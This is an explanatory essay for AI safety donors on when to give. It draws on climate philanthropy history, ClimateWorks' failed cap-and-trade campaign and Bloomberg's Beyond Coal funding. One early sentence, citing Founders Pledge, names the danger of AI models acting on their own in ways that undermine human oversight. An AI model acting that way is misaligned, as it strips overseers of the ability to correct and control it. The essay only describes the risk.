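# When to give to AI safety: what climate and pandemic philanthropy show about early and late donations

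## What a donor decides when choosing between giving now and giving later

Donors have to choose when to give as well as where. A foundation with $100 million to spend on a problem can spend it all this year, spread it over ten years, or invest it and wait for a better opportunity. Philosophers, charity evaluators and foundation staff have argued over that choice since the early 2010s. Most of them belong to or have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

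The choice between giving now and giving later is especially pressing for AI safety donors because funding for the field is growing fast. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, said in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Funding for climate change and pandemic preparedness grew in a similar way earlier. In both fields, private donors paid for work that few others would fund, then public attention jumped and larger sums followed. Donors can now compare the effects of the early and late money.

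### The three fields and who gives to them

AI safety is technical and policy work to keep AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises company founders on their giving, describes dangers including models that could help someone make a catastrophic bioweapon and models that act on their own in ways that undermine human oversight. Climate mitigation means cutting the greenhouse gas emissions that warm the planet, such as by replacing coal plants with wind and solar power. Pandemic preparedness is work that has to happen before an outbreak, such as watching for new pathogens and developing vaccines against them. It overlaps with biosecurity, which also covers the accidental or deliberate release of a pathogen.

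Foundations supply much of the private money. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up one of them, Good Ventures, which Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) advises on grants. Individuals give less, but they can sometimes give where a foundation cannot. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay urging AI safety donors to give quickly, notes that US law caps a donor's direct gifts to a political campaign at $7,000, so the number of donors matters more there than how rich any of them is.

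Regranting organisations, which take money from several donors and make grants with it, fall between the two. Founders Pledge runs pooled funds and argues that pooling lets it fill gaps and make urgent grants. *We need unhobbled donors* objects that donors with different ideas of what will work end up backing one averaged view.

### What the next dollar does

Most mistakes about timing start with confusing past results with future ones. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021) gives an invented example about malaria nets. The first $1 million goes to the districts with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 per life. The next $2 million goes to districts with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 per life. The average for the full $3 million is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who arrives after the first million pays $8,000. A donor can only decide how to give the *marginal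 dollar*, which is the next dollar given to a field, as distinct from the average dollar already spent there.

*Neglectedness* is how little money and work a problem receives for its size. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* compares cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer causes about eight times as many deaths, but it receives over $80 billion a year in research money, against $800 million for tuberculosis. That is about twelve times as much per death. Donors often take neglectedness as a sign that a further dollar will do more, since the first funders tend to pick the best projects. But a problem may lack money because nobody knows how to solve it, and some projects, such as vaccine trials, produce no result below a minimum amount of funding.

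A gift also changes what other people do with their money. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* illustrates this with a wedding registry. If a great-aunt has bought the toaster, the next guest will not buy a second one. This is *displacement*, where a gift pays for something that another funder would have paid for anyway. But if guests have bought six of the twelve place settings, a later guest may decide to complete the set. This is *crowding in*, where early money or public attention draws more funders into a field.

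The effect can be large. GiveWell estimated the chance that, without its money, one of the two biggest malaria funders would fund a programme that gives children malaria medicine in the season when the disease spreads. The chance was 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. GiveWell also estimated that money from one of those funders, the Global Fund, would do about 14% as much good elsewhere. On those figures alone, a donated dollar keeps roughly 83% of its apparent value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. When a reader asked where the probabilities came from, a GiveWell employee replied that they were necessarily subjective guesses.

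Such corrections leave the gift's *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened with the gift and what would have happened without it. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes a case where a charity spends $5,000 to get a pill distributed, which saves 1,000 lives. The government spends another $5,000 on the distribution, money that would otherwise have saved 250 lives. The charity's counterfactual impact is therefore 750 lives, at a little under $7 each. Crowding in other funders is worth less than the sum they contribute, because their money had other uses.

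Giving is also limited by a field's *absorptive capacity*, which is how much new money its organisations and people can spend well in a given year. A laboratory of ten people that suddenly receives a budget for fifty cannot find forty good researchers within a few months, so the money sits in the bank or pays for weaker hires. Funders have limited capacity too. Coefficient Giving names its own staff time as the main constraint on its growth.

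A *policy window*, an idea from the political scientist John Kingdon, is a limited period in which a law or programme that was out of reach can pass. *Assessing agricultural gene editing regulation in Latin America*, which applies Kingdon's theory, says that elections, bad events and new international agreements can open a window, and that advocates who miss one must wait for the next. The SARS outbreak of 2003 opened one in Britain. Officials had talked for years about bringing health into foreign policy, and the outbreak gave them the occasion for *Health is Global*, a government-wide strategy. *Understanding how and why health is integrated into foreign policy* attributes the strategy to the outbreak, the earlier preparation and an apparent wish to repair Britain's reputation after the Iraq war.

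### Reasons for giving early

The most common argument for giving early is that early donors find the cheapest opportunities. MacAskill gives the example of smallpox in *When should an effective altruist donate?* Eradicating it cost about $1.6 billion in today's money and saved at least 60 million lives, or around $27 a life. Polio and measles have proved harder and more expensive to eradicate. Lead poisoning is a more recent example of a field with few funders. It kills over 1.5 million people a year, yet philanthropists gave only $10–15 million annually to prevent it before Coefficient Giving launched a fund for it in 2024. The fund gave $42 million in its first year, which more than tripled the rate of giving.

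The longer history of foundations gives the argument some support. Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories* reviews a casebook of 100 leading foundation initiatives since 1900. Only 22 of the 100 dated from before 1950, but those 22 included nine of the 14 that its author found most impressive. One possible reason is that governments have since expanded into the same areas. US public spending on health, for example, rose from 0.26% of national output in 1902 to 7.06% in 2009. This explanation is unproven, and older projects have also had longer to show results.

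Organisations take years to become useful. Coefficient Giving argues that they need "calendar time" to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* recounts that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation began its campaign against smoking in 1991 and was spending about $20 million a year by 1993, but neither tobacco policy nor smoking rates moved much until after 1996. A donor who had waited for the political mood to change would have had no researchers or campaigners in place when it did.

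Early money can also shape what a field becomes, which is the case for *field-building*, or spending on the people, organisations and ideas that a field will need later. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes how the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations helped start the first American bioethics institutes around 1970, when the medical profession had little interest in the subject. When government commissions and courts took up medical ethics over the next two decades, bioethicists were the recognised experts, and they influenced early laws that still matter. Early efforts can also harm a field. Advocates of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and of molecular nanotechnology courted the public before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Muehlhauser thinks the resulting hostility may have held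 back both fields.

Wise (2013) warns in *Giving now vs. later* that people may grow less altruistic with age and never give what they meant to. A donor-advised fund, an account that commits money to charity at once and pays it out later, removes most of that risk, but the money could still arrive too late. People with *short timelines*, who expect AI to be able to transform society within a few years, may see little use for a grant in 2035.

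### Reasons for waiting

Donors who wait can invest their money and give more later. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia on condition that the cities wait 200 years to spend it. By 1990, Boston had $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020). The gain is smaller over periods that a living donor might care about. MacAskill estimates that a real return of 5% a year multiplies a gift by 4.3 over thirty years. He suspects that investment growth is the least important consideration, though the most discussed, because charitable programmes can differ in cost-effectiveness by factors of tens or hundreds.

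If they differ that much, then learning which ones are good matters more than earning interest. A donor who waits gets new research almost free, since other people pay for it. Most of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed expected ten years of learning to outweigh anything that might lower the value of later gifts, including the arrival of more funders. Founders Pledge itself found it somewhat plausible that the arrival of new funders would outweigh the learning. But donors can learn some things only by giving, since a grant to an untested organisation is often the only way to find out whether it is any good.

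Waiting also keeps choices open, because a donor who invests this year can still give next year but cannot take back a donation. MacAskill bases a strategy on this, "watch then pounce", and illustrates it with an example in which the best opportunity today has a value of 1. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new one worth 2 appears; if none does, the best existing opportunity loses a fifth of its value. After seven years the chance that the better one has appeared is 52%, so the expected value of waiting for it is 0.52 × 2 = 1.04, slightly more than giving at once. Waiting can therefore do more good even while opportunities are getting worse on average. The calculation leaves out investment returns and counts the money as worthless if nothing better appears, both of which make waiting look worse. But the donor has to be able to wait seven years, since after six the expected value is only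 0.94.

In these fields, the opportunity a donor waits for may well be a crisis. An outbreak can make politicians receptive to a programme they ignored the year before, as SARS did in Britain. AI safety writers hope for something similar from a *warning shot*, a harmful but limited event that shows a larger danger is real. A donor who still has money at that point can fund work that they couldn't if they had given it all away five years earlier.

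### What past cases can teach

To learn about timing from an episode in climate or pandemic philanthropy, a donor needs to know how much money there was, what it bought, who else would have paid, and how the value of a further dollar changed once other funders arrived. Knowing what a gift bought is not enough, because the gift may have displaced a government grant. Even a large counterfactual impact proves little about timing by itself, since the same gift ten years later might have done as much. A donor has reason to give early if the value of a further dollar will fall over time, and reason to wait if it will rise.

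The answers will be rough because there have been few large philanthropic campaigns, and researchers do not pick which ones to study at random. Muehlhauser chose cases partly for their likeness to the young field of AI risk research and partly because good sources existed. Most failures are never written up. The casebook of 100 initiatives contains no failure stories or dissenting views, so Open Philanthropy could not tell how many failures there were for each success. Karnofsky asked several scholars for a study of policy giving across many efforts and found that none seemed to exist. He also noticed that the largest claims of impact were generally the hardest to check.

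Luck makes it hard to draw lessons even from a careful comparison. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared the campaigns for US health care reform and for a law to limit carbon emissions. Both lasted a decade or more and had ample money, experienced advocates and business support. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the carbon bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt allow that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". A historian who studied only the health campaign would probably have drawn confident lessons from its tactics.

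Soskis (2015), in *An Update on Open Philanthropy’s History of Philanthropy Project*, found that accounts of the health care law tend to credit the groups that made the final push over the funders who had spent decades laying the groundwork. This bias is especially a problem for a donor choosing when to give, because it makes late donations look more effective than they were. The emphasis on famous old successes has the opposite effect, and we can't tell whether the two biases cancel out.

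All of this is hard to judge because nobody saw what would have happened without the gift. Nearly everyone Soskis interviewed was fairly sure that philanthropy had affected the health care law, but nearly all struggled to say which grant had done so, or when. A funder of many similar projects can partly address this problem. GiveWell, for example, has occasionally gone back to programmes it turned down to see how many found money elsewhere. A national climate law or a new vaccine has no similar group of rejected projects for comparison, so an estimate of what would have happened without the donor has to rely on the timing of other funders' decisions and the testimony of people who were there, many of whom had reason to claim credit.

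## ClimateWorks and the failed push for a US climate law, 2007 to 2010

### The Energy Foundation and the states

In 1991 the Rockefeller Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the MacArthur Foundation set up the Energy Foundation, a regranting organisation for climate and energy. *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018) reports that the Energy Foundation's staff concentrated grants on policies that shift markets towards renewable power and energy efficiency. Campaigners could apply to one office for money from several foundations, and the foundations avoided paying twice for the same work.

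The Energy Foundation takes credit for renewable-energy mandates in dozens of states, a wind industry in the Midwest and a solar industry on the West Coast, all in its first twenty years. The mandates require electricity companies to get a set share of their power from sources such as wind. Gunther (2018), in *The failure of climate philanthropy*, is scathing about most climate foundations but agrees that this one laid the groundwork for policies that 29 states adopted. Neither source estimates how many of those states would have acted without it. But working state by state gave the funders many separate chances, since a defeat in one state did not end the campaign in the next.

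Some critics thought the foundation had too much control over the movement. The journalist Mark Dowie called its approach "one track" and reported that grantees who questioned its policy goals were warned they could lose their funding. But when two scholars, Delfin and Tang, later examined the grants, they found that money had gone to local activists as well as to national centrist groups.

### Design to Win and the cost of delay

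In 2006 the Hewlett Foundation and several other funders hired the firm California Environmental Associates to work out what a much larger climate effort should fund. The firm interviewed more than 150 experts and published its recommendations as *Design to Win* (2007). It estimated that philanthropists gave about $210 million a year to climate work and urged them to give more than $600 million. For comparison, US donors had given $3.2 billion to health and $1.5 billion to the arts in 2004, according to a passage from the report quoted by Global Energy Monitor. The $210 million was a low estimate because it came from interviews with officials at only 28 foundations and left out money for reducing deforestation.

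The consultants also argued for giving early. According to CEA Consulting's *A coordinated philanthropic approach to climate change*, they ranked each way of cutting carbon by how much it could save and whether it would prevent "lock-in". Once built, a coal plant can run for decades. A donor who helps stop it at the planning stage prevents all of its emissions, while a donor who arrives ten years later has to persuade the owner to close a working plant. Early money is therefore worth more, even if no other funder enters the field and even if the later donor knows much more.

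*Design to Win* put a binding international agreement and cap-and-trade laws in the United States and the European Union at the top of its recommendations. Under cap and trade, a government sets a limit on total emissions that falls over time, issues permits that add up to the limit, and lets companies trade them. Congress had used the method against acid rain in 1990, and emissions fell further, and at a lower cost, than forecasters had expected. But Nisbet (2011), in *Climate Shift*, found almost nothing in *Design to Win* about the politics of passing such a law.

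### A billion dollars and a grid

The Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations created ClimateWorks in 2008 to carry out the plan and committed more than $1.1 billion to it. Hewlett's share was $500 million, the largest grant in its history, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*. Spread over five years, the pledges came to about $220 million a year, roughly as much as the whole field had been giving. ClimateWorks would pass much of the money to regional foundations. For example, it funded a programme that helped Chinese cement factories adopt cleaner production methods.

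*Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) describes how the new foundation chose its targets. ClimateWorks paid the consulting firm McKinsey nearly $45 million, mainly for a strategy to cut as much carbon as possible by 2030. The planners divided the world into six regions and the economy into five sectors (power, industry, buildings, transport and forests), then estimated how much carbon could be cut in each of the 30 squares of the resulting grid, which staff called the "Sudoku".

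A grid like this shows where the carbon is. To choose a grant, a donor also needs to know how likely a government is to adopt the policy and how much the grant would change that likelihood. Both are far harder to estimate and can change within months.

ClimateWorks invested heavily in two political efforts that both failed: the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen in December 2009 and the cap-and-trade bill in Congress. Campaigners had hoped that a new US law would allow the country to lead at Copenhagen, so the summit was more likely to fail if the bill stalled.

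To see where the money went, Nisbet collected records of 1,248 grants that nine allied foundations, including ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation, made between 2008 and 2010. They came to $368 million. Some records were missing, and he thought the true total might exceed $560 million. Just 25 organisations received $182 million, or 49% of the recorded sum, and 14 of those 25 were leaders of the push for cap and trade. (His 2018 article dates the same $368 million to 2008–2011 and puts the share at more than half.)

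Only $39 million of the total, about 11%, went to activities that Nisbet could link to cap and trade. That figure may be too low, since groups could also spend their general funds on the bill, but it is less than ClimateWorks paid McKinsey. Most of the billion dollars was for work that did not depend on one Senate vote.

### Why the bill failed

The campaign for the bill relied on the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups. Its members negotiated a detailed proposal and published it in January 2009, days before Barack Obama took office. In June the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. The Senate was harder, because overcoming a filibuster there took 60 of 100 votes. Similar bills had won 43 votes in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008. In July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill without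 holding a vote.

Many people blamed the recession for the bill's failure. Public concern about climate change had peaked in 2006 and 2007, when unemployment was at its lowest in a decade, and it fell as people lost their jobs. But Skocpol points out in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that the House passed the bill in the middle of the slump, and that Congress passed the equally ambitious health care law nine months later. So the recession did not make a climate law impossible, though it could still have reduced the number of votes for the bill enough to matter.

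Environmental leaders also complained that Obama had put health care first. Skocpol heard health care campaigners complain about his leadership too, even though they won. She doubts that Obama could have persuaded enough Republicans to vote for the climate bill, however hard he tried.

Her own explanation is that the climate campaign had no base outside Washington. Health campaigners had built one. Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation with no history in health policy, began funding a coalition called Health Care for America Now in early 2008 and eventually gave it $27 million. The coalition raised $47 million in all, including money from other donors and its own members, and used it to organise unions and community groups in dozens of states. When protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, filled legislators' public meetings in August 2009, the health coalition was eventually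 able to send its own supporters. The main climate equivalent, Clean Energy Works, was still getting started.

Luers (2013) agrees that foundations had neglected the public in favour of policy and technical work, but does not think this was the only reason for the defeat. The activist Mike Tidwell, who saw the local campaign first-hand, wrote in Grist that the organising that did take place mostly failed to persuade people, because they could not follow the bill and saw no direct benefit to themselves. If he is right, more organisers would not have helped without a simpler bill.

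A bigger problem with the comparison is that the climate bill needed Republican votes. Health care passed the Senate in December 2009 with the votes of 58 Democrats, two allied independents and no Republicans, but Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to oppose the climate bill. In the House, 44 Democrats voted against it, and it passed only because eight Republicans voted for it. A network that kept Democrats loyal was therefore worth much more to the health campaign. By Skocpol's own account, Republican senators feared losing their party's nomination to Tea Party challengers, and it is hard to see how a liberal coalition could have protected them from that.

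John McCain had sponsored two earlier climate bills but faced a conservative challenger in 2010 and stopped supporting climate legislation. Lindsey Graham negotiated with Democrats for months before backing out (Grist, 2010).

The opposition had funding as well as voter support. Libertarian-leaning foundations gave more than $550 million to free-market think tanks and conservative groups during the 2000s. But Nisbet estimates that environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, while the conservative groups and industry associations opposing them spent $259 million. He suggests that the effort to pass cap and trade may have been the best-financed political cause in American history.

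The totals make the environmental side look stronger than it was. US tax law restricts lobbying by charities, and only 19% of the environmental groups' climate spending (roughly $75 million) came from organisations free of those limits, compared with about two-thirds of their opponents' spending (roughly $173 million). The environmental groups also had corporate allies who could lobby without limit, which narrowed the gap.

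Some of the campaign's money also helped its opponents raise more, although donors usually hope that a large public commitment will attract allies. In 2008 Al Gore announced that his Alliance for Climate Protection would spend $300 million over three years on persuading the public. It spent $34 million on advertising in 2009. A coal industry group cited the promised $100 million a year when asking its own members for money, and increased its advertising budget to $31 million.

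Other critics, such as Daniel Sarewitz and Roger Pielke Jr., thought the funders had backed too few technologies. The foundations gave little for nuclear power or for capturing carbon from power plants, both of which many conservatives supported. The critics argued that leaving these out deepened the partisan divide and removed opportunities for compromise. That may be a fair criticism of the funders' plan for cutting emissions, but it explains less well why the bill failed. According to Skocpol, no energy bill could have come close to 60 votes by July 2010.

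### Timing, strategy or concentration

Hewlett and Packard commissioned a case study of ClimateWorks' first years from Gayle Peterson, a philanthropy consultant. She found that the organisation lacked a clear structure, did not collaborate or listen well, failed to attract other funders, and took too little account of changing attitudes and outside events. She later called ClimateWorks "a billion-dollar bet that went bust". Gunther quotes a description of the effort as both "brilliant" and "an epic failure" from what appears to be the same study. That study became public only through the leaked emails of John Podesta, a ClimateWorks board member.

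Little of this suggests that the money came too early. ClimateWorks and the health coalition both received their first large grants in 2008, about a year before the policy window opened, and the health coalition used the time well. Funders who waited would have missed the window. By 2011, environmental groups had given up hope of a comprehensive climate law until at least 2013. The funders had also pledged their money over five years, so after the defeat they still had some money left for later opportunities, such as the campaign to close coal plants.

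A better criticism is that ClimateWorks grew too fast. It was new and had about as much money to spend each year as its entire field had been giving, so it was likely to struggle to use the money well. The muddled structure that Peterson found is what one would expect from such rapid growth. ClimateWorks' payments to McKinsey would have covered nearly all of the cost of the health coalition's two-year campaign.

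Most of the evidence points to a mistake in strategy. The campaign's leaders assumed that winning over large companies would bring Republican votes. Skocpol argues that they could have seen the problem in the League of Conservation Voters' scorecards, which record how members of Congress vote on the environment and already showed very few moderate Republicans. She accepts that the plan did not look irrational in early 2009, when both presidential candidates had just campaigned for some form of cap and trade. The bet may still have been a good one despite the loss, since a small chance of a national climate law could have justified a large grant. But with a better estimate of the Republican vote, the funders might have spent less on negotiation in Washington and more in the states, where the Energy Foundation had already had some success.

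Concentrating the funding made that mistake more damaging, because nine foundations were following the same plan and shared its assumptions about Congress. No large funder among them was putting serious money into strategies that would work if those assumptions were wrong. After the defeat, Teles and Schmitt were among those who recommended "spread betting", in which funders back a wider range of groups and strategies. Spreading money has a drawback when a campaign needs a minimum amount to have any chance. But the climate campaign's donors could have paid for a national field organisation as large as the health coalition's and still had most of their money left.

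The funders' money probably displaced little other funding, because no government was going to pay for a campaign to pass its own climate law, and few other foundations were giving much to the problem. But donations can achieve very little even when nobody else would have made them.

### How ClimateWorks changed after 2012

Charlotte Pera took over as chief executive in 2012, and ClimateWorks stopped trying to direct the field. That November, about 20 people from its three founding funders met at Hewlett. The meeting grew into the Funders Table, where major climate foundations share plans and, when they choose to, combine their money. ClimateWorks built a database of who was funding what, and moved its own grants towards international work that nobody else was paying for. Gunther credits ClimateWorks with coordinating efforts to help developing countries replace polluting refrigerants.

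ClimateWorks's supporters say it also helped enlarge the field. The foundation's own *Amplifying Climate Philanthropy* (2020) makes this claim and reports more than $1 billion in grants to over 500 organisations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Can Philanthropy Curb Climate Change?* (2022) calls ClimateWorks the most influential voice in climate philanthropy and agrees that it helped boost giving. Larry Kramer, Hewlett's president and a ClimateWorks board member, praised its ability to reinvent itself, but he was not a neutral judge.

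Foundations' climate giving grew about eightfold between 2008 and 2019, but public alarm about the climate also grew, and nobody has separated its effect from that of ClimateWorks. Peterson found that ClimateWorks could not attract other funders in its first years, so it is hard to credit the original billion dollars with much of the increase. ClimateWorks's later work is more likely to have contributed. In 2019, for example, it spun off the Climate Leadership Initiative, which advises wealthy donors for free. A year later the novelist MacKenzie Scott gave $125 million to climate causes, including several groups in the ClimateWorks network. The initiative does not name its clients, so outsiders cannot tell whether it influenced the gift.

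In 2020, Edouard Morena, who studies climate philanthropy, repeated the old complaint about concentration, saying that the funders were still a closed network and that groups outside their strategy struggled to get money. Kramer replied that ClimateWorks was winding down its grants to long-standing partners. By then ClimateWorks was also a much smaller part of the field, spending $76–94 million a year when foundations together gave at least $1.6 billion.

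Coordination had become more useful in the meantime. The three foundations at the first meeting had little need for a database to learn one another's plans, but by 2020 the Funders Table had members from about 20 institutions in the United States and Europe, and new donors were asking where to begin.

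## Closing US coal plants with donated money from 2011

In July 2011, a year after the Senate gave up on cap and trade, Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, gave $50 million to the Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign. The Sierra Club, the largest grassroots environmental group in the United States, was already fighting coal plants one at a time, which did not require Congress to act. The gift was meant to expand the campaign from 15 states to 45.

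### Stopping new plants before 2011

Beyond Coal began as a response to energy companies' plans for new coal plants, which numbered about 150 in 2001, according to Inside Climate News' *Sierra Club Chalks Up 100th Victory*. The campaign started in 2002 with three people, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies. Its staff organised local opponents, ran publicity campaigns and took developers to court. They celebrated their 100th defeated plant in July 2009 and had counted 153 by July 2011.

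The recession helped the campaign. Grunwald's *Can the war on coal still be won?* points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, electric utilities cut their forecasts of demand and struggled to justify so many plants. Some of the 153 would probably have failed without any campaign. But the possible gain was large. Sierra Club's *The Coal Stops Here* (2011) estimated that the 150 plants would have emitted 585 million tons of carbon dioxide a year for 50 years.

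Much of the early money for the Sierra Club's anti-coal campaign came from the gas industry, which gave about $26 million between 2007 and 2010 (The World, 2017). Most of it came from Aubrey McClendon, who ran the gas driller Chesapeake Energy and stood to gain if utilities gave up coal. The Club stopped taking the money in 2010 and says it refused another $30 million, according to a TIME article excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ).

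Bloomberg's gift therefore probably displaced little other funding, since the Club had already turned away the most willing alternative funder. But the gas money had averaged about $6.5 million a year and Bloomberg's $50 million came to $12.5 million a year, so up to about half of the gift may have only replaced the lost gas money instead of paying for growth.

The campaign had also chosen the country's existing coal plants as its next target before Bloomberg arrived. Its plans for 2010, which Grist published, included a two-decade effort to replace those plants with clean energy.

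### What Bloomberg's money paid for

The $50 million covered a third of a projected four-year budget of $150 million. The Club planned to expand its full-time campaign staff from 100 to 200, and it sent lawyers to hearings that environmentalists had rarely attended.

In many states a public commission decides how much a utility can charge its customers. A utility that wants to fit an old coal plant with pollution controls asks the commission to let it recover the cost through higher bills. If the commission refuses, closing the plant may be the cheaper choice. For decades only utilities, consumer advocates and big industrial customers took part in these hearings, the campaign's director, Mary Anne Hitt, told Storrow (2019), in *How much credit can Beyond Coal claim for plant closures?*

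Grunwald watched one of the hearings in Oklahoma City. Oklahoma Gas & Electric wanted the largest rate increase in the state's history to upgrade a coal plant. Kristin Henry, a Sierra Club lawyer, got an executive to admit that the company's coal power cost more than local wind power. He also admitted that its forecast assumed no new coal regulations for 30 years, although the federal government was finalising four that year. Henry argued that the upgrade would raise customers' bills and never mentioned the climate. Lawyers for Walmart and the state's hospitals made the same argument, and in 2015 the commission rejected the upgrade.

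In April 2015 Bloomberg added $30 million, and Bloomberg Philanthropies announced that a group of more than a dozen funders aimed to match it. His gift may have crowded in less than the full match, because the group included the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations, which had funded climate work for years and may have moved some of the money from other climate grants. In 2017 Bloomberg committed $64 million to Beyond Coal and several other groups, including the Energy Foundation (Bloomberg Philanthropies, *Bloomberg Announces $64 Million in New Funding to Move America Beyond Coal*, 2017). In 2019 he announced $500 million for a broader campaign, Beyond Carbon, to close the remaining coal plants by 2030, stop new gas plants and elect politicians who favour climate action.

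The table lists the gifts alongside the Sierra Club's count of coal plant closures since 2010, which includes closures that owners have announced but not yet carried out. The last two counts come from the Sierra Club (2021) and Grunwald.

| Date | New money from Bloomberg | Plants retired or due to retire |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | $50 million | Nearly 10% of the fleet |
| April 2015 | $30 million | 187 |
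| October 2017 | $64 million, shared with other groups | 259 |
| June 2019 | $500 million for Beyond Carbon | 289 of 530 |
| Spring 2021 | – | 339 |
| Late 2025 | – | 390 |

### How much credit the campaign deserves

In 2015 Bloomberg called the retirements, and the fall in carbon pollution that followed, "the direct result of our Beyond Coal campaign". Two years later he said that local groups had "combined with market forces", which is easier to defend. Fracking had made natural gas cheap, and wind and solar prices had dropped. Most coal plants were old, and many needed expensive equipment to meet new federal limits on mercury and smog and stay open.

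Several outside analysts think these pressures mattered more than the campaign. Hans Daniels, who ran the consultancy Doyle Trading Consultants, told Storrow that the campaign's impact had "paled" next to economics. Shipman (2018) describes a study co-led by the economist Harrison Fell that found that cheap gas and wind power, rather than environmental rules, caused most of coal's decline between 2008 and 2013. But Fell's team studied how much electricity came from coal, and a utility can run a plant less without closing it. Their data also end only about two years after Bloomberg's first gift.

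Leah Stokes, who studies climate policy, gave Storrow a more favourable view. She argued that cheap gas could not close plants in every state, because some commissions were inclined to protect them, and that in those states somebody had to argue with the utilities.

*Kicking Ash* (Drake and York, 2021) gives the most direct estimate. It covers coal units (a plant often has several) from 2008 to 2016, when 348 units retired or switched to gas, and uses a statistical model to estimate how much each pressure shortened a unit's life with the others held constant. It found that units targeted by Beyond Coal closed 24.4 months early on average, a larger effect per unit than any other factor had. Federal regulation had a larger total effect because it reached more units. In a summary for The Conversation, the researchers estimated that one rule, on pollution that drifts across state lines, cut operation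 by about 21 months per unit and 1,170 years in total.

Drake and York found no significant effect from low gas prices, which surprised them and is hard to reconcile with Fell's result. One possible reason is that gas became cheaper across the whole country at once, which left few unaffected plants for comparison. Their estimate of the campaign's effect may also be too high, because Beyond Coal targeted the least efficient plants, many of which would have closed early anyway. A model can adjust for a plant's age or size, but not for everything the campaign's lawyers knew about the plant's finances.

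Dividing the credit for a closure into shares may not make sense, because a closure that needs several causes at once can be credited in full to each of them. Henry's case in Oklahoma depended on cheap wind power and the new federal rules, but the commission might have approved the upgrade if nobody had challenged the company's forecast.

### What each closure cost

A donor still needs some estimate of what the money bought. Nearly 10% of the fleet, or about 50 of the 530 plants, was already due to retire when Bloomberg first gave. That leaves about 137 of the 187 closures counted by April 2015. Suppose the campaign spent its full $150 million budget over those years:

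- If it caused 5% of the 137 closures, it closed about seven plants at $22 million each.
- If it caused 20%, it closed about 27 plants at $5.5 million each.
- If it caused 50%, it closed about 69 plants at $2.2 million each.

The calculation uses the whole budget because other donors paid for two-thirds of the work. Dividing only Bloomberg's $50 million by the number of closures would make each closure appear to cost a third of what it did.

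Drake and York's estimate implies that the campaign mostly made plants close sooner, so its cost can also be calculated per year of operation prevented. If the campaign made all 137 plants close two years early, it prevented 274 years of operation at about $550,000 each. Hitt wrote in *Bloomberg doubles down* that retiring one plant can prevent 29 premature deaths a year, which would mean about $19,000 per death prevented. But Drake and York also estimated that other coal units made up 40% of the lost output, which raises the cost to about $31,000. Even that is optimistic, because it relies on the campaign's own health figure and assumes that the campaign affected every closure. However, it leaves out any climate benefits, which were a large part of the reason for the campaign.

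### How far the closures have lasted

The US has not returned to building coal plants on any significant scale. The newest one opened around 2013. The campaign's victories over existing plants have been less secure. Oklahoma's attorney general appealed the 2015 decision, and the commission reversed it under political pressure. Henry won in the state supreme court in 2018, but by then the utility had gone ahead with the upgrade, and the commission later let it charge customers for the work.

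Since 2025 the federal government has used emergency powers to stop plants from closing. The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to shut on 31 May 2025. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled 3–0 that the Department of Energy had exceeded its authority (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). Despite the ruling, the department issued a seventh order two months later to keep the plant open. The plant's owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping Campbell open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order*).

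The latest order expires on 12 February 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026). By then Campbell will have stayed open for more than 20 months past its planned closing date. If Drake and York are right, Beyond Coal brought forward a typical closure by 24 months, so the delay at Campbell will be nearly as long.

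By September 2026, such orders covered units at six coal plants and one gas plant, according to Kelly, Jagetia and Hauser (2026) in *The health harms of keeping fossil fuel plants from retiring*. They wrote it for the Environmental Defense Fund, which is challenging the orders in court. Howland (2026) found in *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* that two of the six plants that received orders in 2025 generated no electricity in the first quarter of 2026.

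The orders only partly explain why closures have slowed. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) reports that less than one gigawatt of coal capacity retired in 2025, the least since 2009. Plant owners also cited rising demand for electricity and worries about reliability. Coal plants generated 13% more power in 2025 than in 2024, according to *Trump has overseen larger coal decline than any other US president* (Evans, 2026).

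Coal's decline may have paused rather than ended. Trump also tried to rescue coal in his first term, yet Evans calculates that the country has lost 57 gigawatts of coal capacity during his two terms so far, compared with 48 under Obama and 41 under Biden. Canary Media's *Power sector emissions set to fall in US amid lower coal use* reports that power plants are on track to emit less carbon dioxide in 2026 than in 2025, despite record demand.

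### Why 2011 was a good time to give

By 2011 coal was getting more expensive, gas was cheap and demand for electricity was flat. In 2001, a gift to close existing plants would have paid lawyers to argue against a cheap source of power.

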